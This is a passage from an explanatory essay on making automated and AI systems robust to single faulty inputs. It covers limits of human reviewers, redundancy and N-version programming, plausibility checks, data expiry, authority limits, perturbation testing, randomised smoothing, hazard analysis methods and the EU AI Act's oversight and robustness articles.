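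Authority to stop is necessary, but it doesn't help a reviewer who sees no reason to use it. The operator in Tempe could have braked at any moment. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection if doctors still accept planted errors after 20 hours of training. Requiring two separate confirmations is better founded, provided the two people don't work from the same poor photograph. Reviewers will also stop some decisions that are correct. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the reviewer in the worked example would halt about 200 of them, and if the employer punished those halts, the reviewer would soon quit using the stop button.

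### Whether oversight rules legitimise faulty systems

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, thinks laws requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, as experiments on automation bias show. He also argued that the promise of human oversight makes it acceptable for governments to use algorithms that would otherwise look too unreliable or unfair, and shifts blame for errors to the human overseer. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

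Gaube and colleagues accept much of the diagnosis. They warn that poor oversight can create an illusion of control, leaving people responsible for harm they can't prevent. But they argue that oversight can be designed properly. They treat it as one safeguard among several and divide it into layers. Someone corrects individual outputs as they appear, developers look for patterns over weeks and can retrain the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. If a radiologist misses one wrong rating, others could still discover that the AI is often wrong.

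The other reply to Green is that imperfect reviewers still catch errors. The reviewer in the worked example prevents 6 of 10, which benefits the patients or passengers concerned even though 4 remain. This is a good argument for adding a reviewer to a system that an organisation would have used anyway. It fails if the organisation uses the system only because it has a reviewer, because the alternative is then not using the system, and all 4 remaining errors count against the decision to use it.

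Green's requirement of evidence seems the best part of his proposal, and it doesn't depend on his pessimism about reviewers. Morey and colleagues make a similar recommendation from engineering: test people and AI together on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly. Before accepting a human reviewer as a safeguard, a regulator could ask what share of planted errors the actual staff caught, with their usual screens and caseload, and how many correct decisions they stopped. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum catch rate.

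## Designs that keep one input from deciding the outcome

Even a good reviewer misses some errors, so engineers also try to design systems in which one bad input can't cause a dangerous action by itself. They can compare several sources, check values before using them, or limit what the system can do. Each method stops some errors but can introduce others.

### Voting among three gauges

The owners of the hypothetical dam could install three gauges and have the controller use the middle reading. If one gauge shows 20 metres and the others show 8, the valve stays shut. The controller gets a wrong value only when at least two gauges fail at once. Let *p* be the probability that any one gauge is faulty on a given day. Exactly two gauges can fail in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three fail with probability *p*³:

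probability of a wrong value = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a wrong reading is about 3 in a million, over 300 times lower than with a single gauge. The formula slightly overstates this chance, because if one gauge reads too high and another too low, the correct reading is still in the middle.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the gauges fail independently. Suppose 10% of each gauge's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as ice or a faulty power supply. The probability of such a failure is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, which is about 33 times the original 3 in a million. Shared causes then account for nearly all the remaining risk:

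| Design | Wrong values from separate faults (per million days) | From shared causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gauge | – | – | 1,000 |
| Three gauges, 10% of failures shared | 2.4 | 100 | 102 |
| Five gauges, 10% shared | 0.007 | 100 | 100 |
| Three gauges, 1% shared | 2.9 | 10 | 13 |

Adding two more gauges of the same kind removes about 2% of the remaining failures, while cutting the portion of failures shared by all the gauges to 1% removes almost 90%. The owners should therefore spend their money on different kinds of gauge with separate power supplies. The shared portion is hard to measure because such failures are rare. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, experts estimate it with a checklist.

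Voting can also reject the only correct source, as the A340's computers did in 1991 when both right-hand vanes were wrong. The comparison also has to run all the time, and on Qantas 72 it did not run at the end of the 1.2-second hold.

### Programs written by separate teams

Three computers that run the same program share all its mistakes, as NATS found with its identical backup. Designers can instead have separate teams write the program from one specification, then use the output that most versions produce. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. After each program passed 200 random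 tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a program they trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual count was 1,255, including two tests in which eight programs failed together.

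About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, one task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and blamed a poor understanding of geometry. Even the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with the others.

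The programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience, so the numbers may not apply to other software. Knight and Leveson claimed only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Some supporters of the method still objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

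Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can show that programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. A billion hours of testing on one computer, for instance, would take over 100,000 years.

AI coding agents have made it easy to write the same program many times. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave a 1986 specification to agents from several companies and obtained 48 programs that passed 200 tests. In a million further tests, 27 of the programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Using different agents often didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs from different agents in which both programs had failures, 87 failed on exactly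 the same inputs.

Ron's team also let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which the researchers consider strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one program, which the other two in a group could easily outvote, failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would be only 173. Most of the remaining failures occurred because many agents mistakenly calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

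The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A random group of three would include at least two of those programs 31% of the time, so groups would average about 131 failures (0.31 × 419). If this is right, voting prevented none of the failures in almost a third of the groups.

Two programs are enough if the system has a safe state to switch to when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe railway software in the Gothenburg area that turned the signals red whenever two programs disagreed. This design stops trains unnecessarily when only one program is wrong, and it can't detect an error when both programs make the same mistake.

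### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check is best at catching large errors, such as a water level above the top of the dam or a dose 27 times the maximum. It can also catch smaller errors by comparing a value with other evidence or with the previous value. It misses a false value that looks normal, unless a second source contradicts it.

The check creates a new risk of rejecting a true but unusual value. In a record flood, the water might rise above the 15-metre dam. A controller that discarded every reading over 15 metres would then leave the valve where it was, just when it most needed to be open. Something similar happened in Warsaw, where the software delayed the brakes of an aircraft that had landed.

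A rejected value also needs a replacement. The A330 held the last good value, which led to the gap at the end of the hold. Citigroup's order screen used a default price of −1, which made the trader's mistaken entry look correct. NATS's software stopped. Designers should test what the system does after a rejection as thoroughly as they test the check itself. They should also place the check after the last step that can alter the value. The Qantas unit's check missed the wrong labels because it ran before the processor attached them.

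### Expiry dates for data

An expiry date would have helped more with the Minab record than a plausibility check. Checking the record alone would have found nothing wrong, because a naval facility is a plausible target. With an expiry date, each record stores the date when someone last verified it, and after a set period the software blocks its use until someone verifies it again. The stored date has to be that of the observation, because copying an old record into a new database creates a new file without updating the information.

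Expiry can block correct records too, and checking them takes work. With 10,000 records and a two-year limit, staff have to verify 5,000 a year, or about 20 every working day. If they can't keep up, they may start renewing dates without checking the records, and old information will be marked as current. Shorter limits for things that change quickly and longer ones for things that rarely do would reduce the work. But a building can become a school the week after somebody has checked it, so an irreversible action needs a fresh check even if the record hasn't expired.

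The effect of expiry should depend on the type of record. A site should stop being a target when its entry on a target list expires, but it should remain protected when its entry on a no-strike list expires. A hospital would likewise be wrong to delete the record of a patient's penicillin allergy because nobody had confirmed it for five years.

### Authority limits, delays and small first steps

An authority limit works even when nobody has foreseen the cause of the error, because it restricts the action and ignores the input. Designers can derive it from the harm they are willing to accept:

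limit = largest acceptable movement ÷ longest time until someone notices

If the campsite floods once the valve has opened 10 units, and the operator may take two hours to notice, the limit on how fast it opens has to be below 5 units an hour. If the valve has to open 20 units in a real flood, this limit delays the full opening by more than four hours, so the operator needs a way to lift the limit, as with a hard stop.

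The limit must apply to the total. Citigroup capped each stock separately, so a basket of 349 stocks could still become very large. A limit can also slow the recovery from an error. The A330's rate limit, for example, let the false angle fall only gradually. Where one direction is clearly safer, the limit should apply only to changes in the other direction.

A delay stops errors that disappear by themselves and gives people time to notice the rest. If the dam's gauge had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a random one-minute spike at each reading, requiring three high readings in a row would reduce the chance of a false start to 1 in a billion. The same rule would only postpone the damage from a gauge stuck at 20. Waiting also does harm when the danger is real, as with Uber's one-second delay.

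A small, reversible first step makes better use of the time. No such step exists for a missile, but a valve controller could open the valve by 2.5 units and wait to see whether the reading responds. If the reading stays at exactly 20, the controller stops and calls the operator. In an extreme flood, though, the level may keep rising with the valve open, and a controller that treated this as a gauge fault would stop too soon.

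### Setting one item aside

Software that processes many items can quarantine one it can't handle and continue with the others. This would have kept NATS's system running. The risk is that nobody deals with the quarantined item and an aircraft arrives without a flight plan, so the system has to alert staff and give them a deadline.

Software also has to keep related items together, which Citigroup's software failed to do with a matched purchase and sale in 2018. It needs a limit on rejections, like the one suggested for NATS, in case the software is at fault.

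### Testing learned models with altered inputs

An engineer can read a threshold or an authority limit in the code, but usually can't find a learned model's shortcuts that way. Testers can look for these shortcuts with perturbation testing. They take a set of real cases, change one detail that should not matter, and count how often the decision changes. They then change one detail that should matter and count how often the decision stays the same.

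The owners of the dam might test their high-water classifier on 300 photographs taken at low water:

| Change | Correct response | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| None, second photograph a minute later | Same answer | 3 (1%) |
| Floodlights switched on | Same answer | 48 (16%) |
| Water edited to above the danger mark | New answer | 210 (70%) |

The second photograph shows how often the answer changes by chance. When we subtract this rate, the floodlights alone change about 15% of the answers. The classifier also fails to respond to dangerous water in 30% of the photographs (last row), so teaching it to ignore floodlights would not be enough.

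Tests that find no changed answers can still miss a rare failure. If 300 tests produce none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1% (3 ÷ 300). To show that a detail changes fewer than one decision in a million, a tester would need about 3 million cases with no changed answers. Combinations are even harder to test, because twenty details that are each present or absent can combine in over a million ways. Testing all 190 pairs is manageable, but it can miss failures that depend on more than two details. The flight plan that stopped NATS's system had to meet six conditions at once.

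Developers can add the altered cases to the training data, which usually makes the model less sensitive to those details. They then need new alterations for the next test, because the old ones only show whether the model has learned the cases it was trained on.

### Randomised smoothing

Perturbation tests cover only the alterations that someone tries. For very small changes to an image, a mathematical guarantee can cover all of them at once. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, wanted to protect classifiers from attackers who alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference. Their method works with any classifier:

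1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies.
3. Return the category that comes up most often. Its probability is *pA*, and that of the runner-up is *pB*.

The answer is then guaranteed to stay the same for any change to the original image smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

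Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1:

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The guarantee holds because most of the noisy copies that could come from a slightly altered image could also have come from the original. Cohen's team worked out the worst classifier that would still have given the original probabilities. In this example, that worst classifier's support for the leading category falls from 90% to about 75% when the image changes by 0.3, and reaches 50% at 0.64. Beyond that distance another category could win, though with a real classifier it may not.

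The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. A radius of 0.64 allows one value to change by 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by about 5 levels each. But brightening all of the about 150,000 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by one level gives a distance of 1.5, so the guarantee doesn't cover that change, even though nobody would notice it.

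More noise increases the radius but makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues report these approximate results for ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories:

| Noise (σ) | Right, with or without a guarantee | Radius | Right, with a guarantee at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

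The method also takes much more computing, since each answer requires many runs. Those runs only estimate *pA* and *pB*, so there is still a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

A certificate of this kind would not have helped in most of the hospital, trading or war cases. Changing "mg" to "mg/kg" alters what a number means, and no amount of pixel noise corresponds to that change. An outdated record involves no change to the input, so a certificate would only confirm that the system keeps giving the same answer to that record, even if that answer is wrong.

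Researchers have derived guarantees for other kinds of change. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), for example, deals with wrong labels in the training data. Each guarantee applies only to the kind of change it was derived for. As of 2026, smoothing still seems to be mainly a research method, and nothing published about the systems in the earlier cases suggests that any of them used it.

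### Readable models and abstention

A readable model lets people see how much each input counts, as when Caruana's team found that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Because that model adds up separate scores, people can also see when one input decides the outcome. Suppose that asthma changes a patient's score by 0.6, and the patient is 0.4 below the threshold for admission. That one entry in the record could decide whether the hospital admits the patient, so the software could prompt a nurse to confirm it. If prompts appeared for too many patients, nurses would start to dismiss them.

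A classifier can also abstain, giving no answer and passing the case to a person. Suppose it makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans, and 30 of them are in the 100 scans it is least certain about. If it abstains on those 100, it makes 20 errors in the other 900, so its error rate falls from 5% to 2.2%, but doctors have 100 more scans to read. Abstention doesn't help with confident mistakes, which classifiers often make when they rely on a shortcut such as recognising which hospital a scan came from.

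Some researchers want software to correct doubtful answers as well as flag them. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, added two small models to an image classifier. One predicts whether an answer is wrong, and the other whether the error is dangerous, meaning that it confuses benign with malignant. If both predictions are positive, the system switches to the most likely diagnosis on the other side. The paper reports 34.1% fewer dangerous errors on skin lesions and 12.6% fewer on prostate tissue. The two kinds of error changed very differently:

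| Images | Malignant classed as benign | Benign classed as malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 67 before, 70 after | 153 before, 75 after |
| Prostate tissue | 136 before, 115 after | 55 before, 52 after |

On skin lesions, the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms, and the system missed three more malignant lesions than before. Reducing false alarms is still useful because they lead to unnecessary surgery, but calling the result a 34% gain in safety is misleading. The added models also use only the original classifier's probabilities, so they add no new evidence about the patient. A doctor given the same doubtful cases could look at the image again or take a biopsy.

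### Pedestrian detection in poor images

A driverless car can't hand every blurred image to a person. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, instead make the car's pedestrian detector more cautious as the image gets worse. The detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence between 0 and 1 and reports those above a threshold. A separate program measures 12 properties of the image, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and calculates a score *L* for how closely they resemble those of the training images. The threshold then follows from

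threshold = ½ tanh(0.15 × (*L* − 33)) + ½, but never more than 0.7

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. For a clear image with a score of 40, the threshold is 0.7. It falls to 0.5 at a score of 33 and to 0.02 at a score of 20, so at 20 the detector reports a pedestrian on very slight evidence.

The researchers compared this with a fixed threshold of 0.7 on two detectors. On the first, the average share of pedestrians found per image rose from 42.8% to 47.4%, while the share of reports that were correct fell from 99.6% to 98.4%. On the second, the share of pedestrians found rose from 60.5% to 62.7%, while the share of correct reports fell from 36.6% to 34.9%.

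The gains are modest, and the first detector still misses more than half of the pedestrians. A fixed threshold below 0.7 would also have found more of them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from measuring image quality. A fairer comparison would use a fixed threshold that produces the same number of false alarms.

This design introduces a new failure, false alarms. Kees and colleagues point out that if the image were completely corrupted, the detector would always report a pedestrian and the car would never drive. Uber added its one-second delay because it feared unnecessary braking, and a developer might likewise respond to a more cautious detector by making the brakes less responsive. The quality score also covers the image as a whole, so it may miss a patch of dirt that hides one person.

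### Finding critical inputs in advance

All these measures cost money, so designers need to know which inputs most need them. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list every component, the ways it can fail, and the consequences of each failure. The dam's gauge could read too high, read too low, stick at one value, or send nothing. Many companies rate each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it happens, and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings. A gauge that reads too high might score 9 × 3 × 8 = 216.

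Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection ratings can rank a nuisance above a catastrophe. A catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect scores 10 × 1 × 2 = 20, while a frequent nuisance might score 3 × 6 × 5 = 90. Teams should therefore look at the most severe failures first, whatever their score. FMEA also usually considers one failure at a time and starts from components that fail. It is good at finding a single gauge or vane that can cause a disaster, but it easily misses accidents like the one in Warsaw, where every component worked as designed.

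STPA starts from the accident. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and ask how each command could be dangerous. For the command that opens the dam's valve, there are four possibilities:

- The controller doesn't open the valve in a flood.
- It opens the valve when the water is low.
- It opens the valve too early or too late, for example before anyone has warned the campers.
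- It stops opening the valve too soon or continues for too long.

The analysts then look for anything that could lead the controller to do this. For every input, they can ask what happens if it is wrong, late, missing, old, in the wrong unit, or correct but misleading. The diagram also includes the human supervisor, so they have to ask why that person might fail to step in. Asking this about MCAS could have led Boeing to identify the stick shaker and the conflicting speed readings that distracted the pilots.

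STPA has weaknesses too. It produces long lists without probabilities, and the results depend on what the analysts know. A team that didn't know that two waypoints can share a name could draw a perfect diagram of NATS's system and still miss the problem. The two methods work well together because analysts can use STPA to find the dangerous commands and FMEA to examine the parts behind them.

### What Article 15 requires

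Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks throughout their lifetime. These systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise from contact with people or other systems. Redundancy, such as a backup or a plan for failing safely, can provide this robustness. If a system keeps learning while in use, its developer must limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. Developers must also protect the system against attackers who tamper with training data or craft inputs to deceive it. The instructions must state the system's accuracy. These duties begin on the same postponed dates as those in Article 14.

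The article sets no numerical limits and doesn't require smoothing, perturbation tests or any other method. It leaves the details largely to technical standards. That is sensible for a law that covers both recruitment software and medical devices, but it could let a developer count an identical backup as redundancy. A standard could close this gap by requiring developers to list every input that can trigger a harmful action on its own, and to show what happens when each one is wrong.

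Developers can't control what customers later feed into a system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses high-risk AI must therefore ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Neither article limits how old the data may be.
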